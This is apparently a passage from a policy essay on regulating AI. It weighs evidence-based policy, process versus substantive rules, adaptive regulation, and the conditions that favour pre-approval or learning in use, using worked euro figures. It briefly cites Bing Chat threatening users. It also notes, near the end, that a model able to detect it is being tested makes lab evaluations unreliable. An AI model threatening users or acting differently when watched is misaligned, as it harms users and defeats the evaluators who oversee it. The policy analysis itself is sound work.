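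Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to waiting for strong evidence before passing any rules. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the available evidence is biased and that companies control much of it. For example, after Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that would have let other developers learn from it.

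Some harms are harder to measure than others. A researcher can easily count a language model's openly racist statements, but subtle differences in how it describes people are harder to detect. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues fear that AI companies will do the same. They criticise an earlier article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), because five of its seventeen authors, including Stoica, had business ties that it did not disclose. The article later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

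This history is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that a particular request for evidence is dishonest, since an industry can exploit a sound scientific principle. The more useful part of the argument is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, such as using it to rank job applicants. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register a system, document its risks or report incidents. Weak evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce incident reporting sooner, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

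A company that doesn't have to assess and document risks may avoid looking for them at all. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that internal documents about a product's faults can help an opponent in court. If every developer has to assess and document risks, no company can protect itself by writing nothing down.

A comparison of how far seven jurisdictions had adopted 15 process goals by February 2025 found that only the EU required developers to gather evidence from use, by monitoring systems after release and reporting on them. Stoica acknowledges that the EU's AI Act requires monitoring but criticises it for relying too much on checks before sale.

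Casper and colleagues are too confident that process rules cost little. They have large developers in mind, many of which had already promised to do much of this work. The paperwork can burden a small company much more. A fair compromise would be to require a few useful measurements from everyone and fuller documentation from companies whose systems could do more damage.

### Regulators that learn

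In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the choice between passing bad rules now and waiting for certainty, because governments can change rules as they learn. Early railway authorities feared that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. Regulators today may be worrying about the wrong AI risks too, but doing nothing also shapes how the technology develops.

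Rules are hard to change because political agreement takes so much effort that few people want to reopen it, and because public institutions tend to value stability. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser therefore want learning to continue throughout the life of a regulation, and want regulators to examine and improve how they learn.

The AI Act's treatment of hiring tools suggests a way to decide how much checking should come before sale. Companies assess their own tools, but the Commission can require outside assessment if those checks prove inadequate. It could announce now that in 2030 it will reassess a random sample of tools and compare the results with the companies' files. If more than a tenth of the tools had serious undisclosed faults, it would propose outside assessment. If almost none did, it would look for checks to drop. Setting the threshold in advance would make it harder for supporters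 or opponents of outside assessment to dismiss a result they disliked.

The Digital Omnibus changed the high-risk rules before they applied, so lawmakers could not have drawn on experience of how the rules worked. Frequent revision also makes companies and investors hesitate, because they can't predict the rules. Announced review dates would limit that uncertainty and still let the regulator correct its mistakes.

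### Conditions that favour each approach

The models and the two-year example suggest five conditions that a regulator should consider.

| Condition | Favours approval first | Favours learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | One failure can do lasting damage to many people | Damage stays limited, and people can recover from it |
| Speed of detection | Harm appears only after years or in a disaster | Harm appears within weeks, and somebody is measuring it |
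| Quality of laboratory tests | Tests catch most harmful systems | Results depend on how people use the system |
| Ability to withdraw | Copies stay in use after a recall | The company can switch off or correct every copy |
| Solvency | The possible damage exceeds what the company can pay | The company or its insurer can pay for the worst case |

Faster detection alone can change which option is better. If a full release in the two-year example revealed the harm after three months instead of a year, its average result would rise from −€20 million to +€130 million. A three-month trial that revealed the harm would do better, at about +€157 million. But if mass use revealed the harm in three months and a small trial took a year, full release would have the better average result. A regulator who chose it would be accepting a 10% chance that a million people lose €500 each, a risk that the average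 does not show.

Laboratory tests have to be very good to replace a trial that works. In the first version of the example, the assessment is worth doing once it catches 55% of harmful systems, but it is better than the trial only if it catches more than 99%. Evaluations of current AI often fail to anticipate its performance in the real world, according to the International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared (cited in Tiedrich, 2026, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*).

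Withdrawal often takes longer than the models assume. Henry and colleagues assume it costs nothing but is permanent. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities, such as mergers, that are costly to undo and whose side effects become known only after they begin. Software that a hospital has built its work around presents a similar problem. If half the users in the two-year example kept using a harmful system after its withdrawal, a full release would result in a net loss of €120 million. The trial's result would worsen by only €1 million, because so few people would have started using the system.

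Solvency is the easiest condition for a regulator to change. The regulator could limit the number of users until the company had enough insurance to compensate all of them, then raise the limit as evidence accumulated. The insurer would also have a reason to examine the company's tests. This wouldn't work for damage that no insurer would cover or that money can't repair.

Many products meet some conditions from each column. The maker of the ranking tool can correct every customer's copy, and laboratory tests can find several kinds of bias, but discrimination may go unnoticed for years. A short laboratory test, repeated for each planned update, would suit the tool better than a long assessment, if the law also required a supervised trial and measurement after sale.

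A general-purpose model that could help someone cause a catastrophe is much harder to regulate. One misuse might do irreversible damage that the company could not pay for. The laboratory tests may also be unreliable, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. Restricted release reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but it is still a trial, and even a small trial loses money in the €5 billion version of the example. Unless the regulator has evidence that the tests catch close to 82% of harmful systems, the example gives no reason to allow the release.
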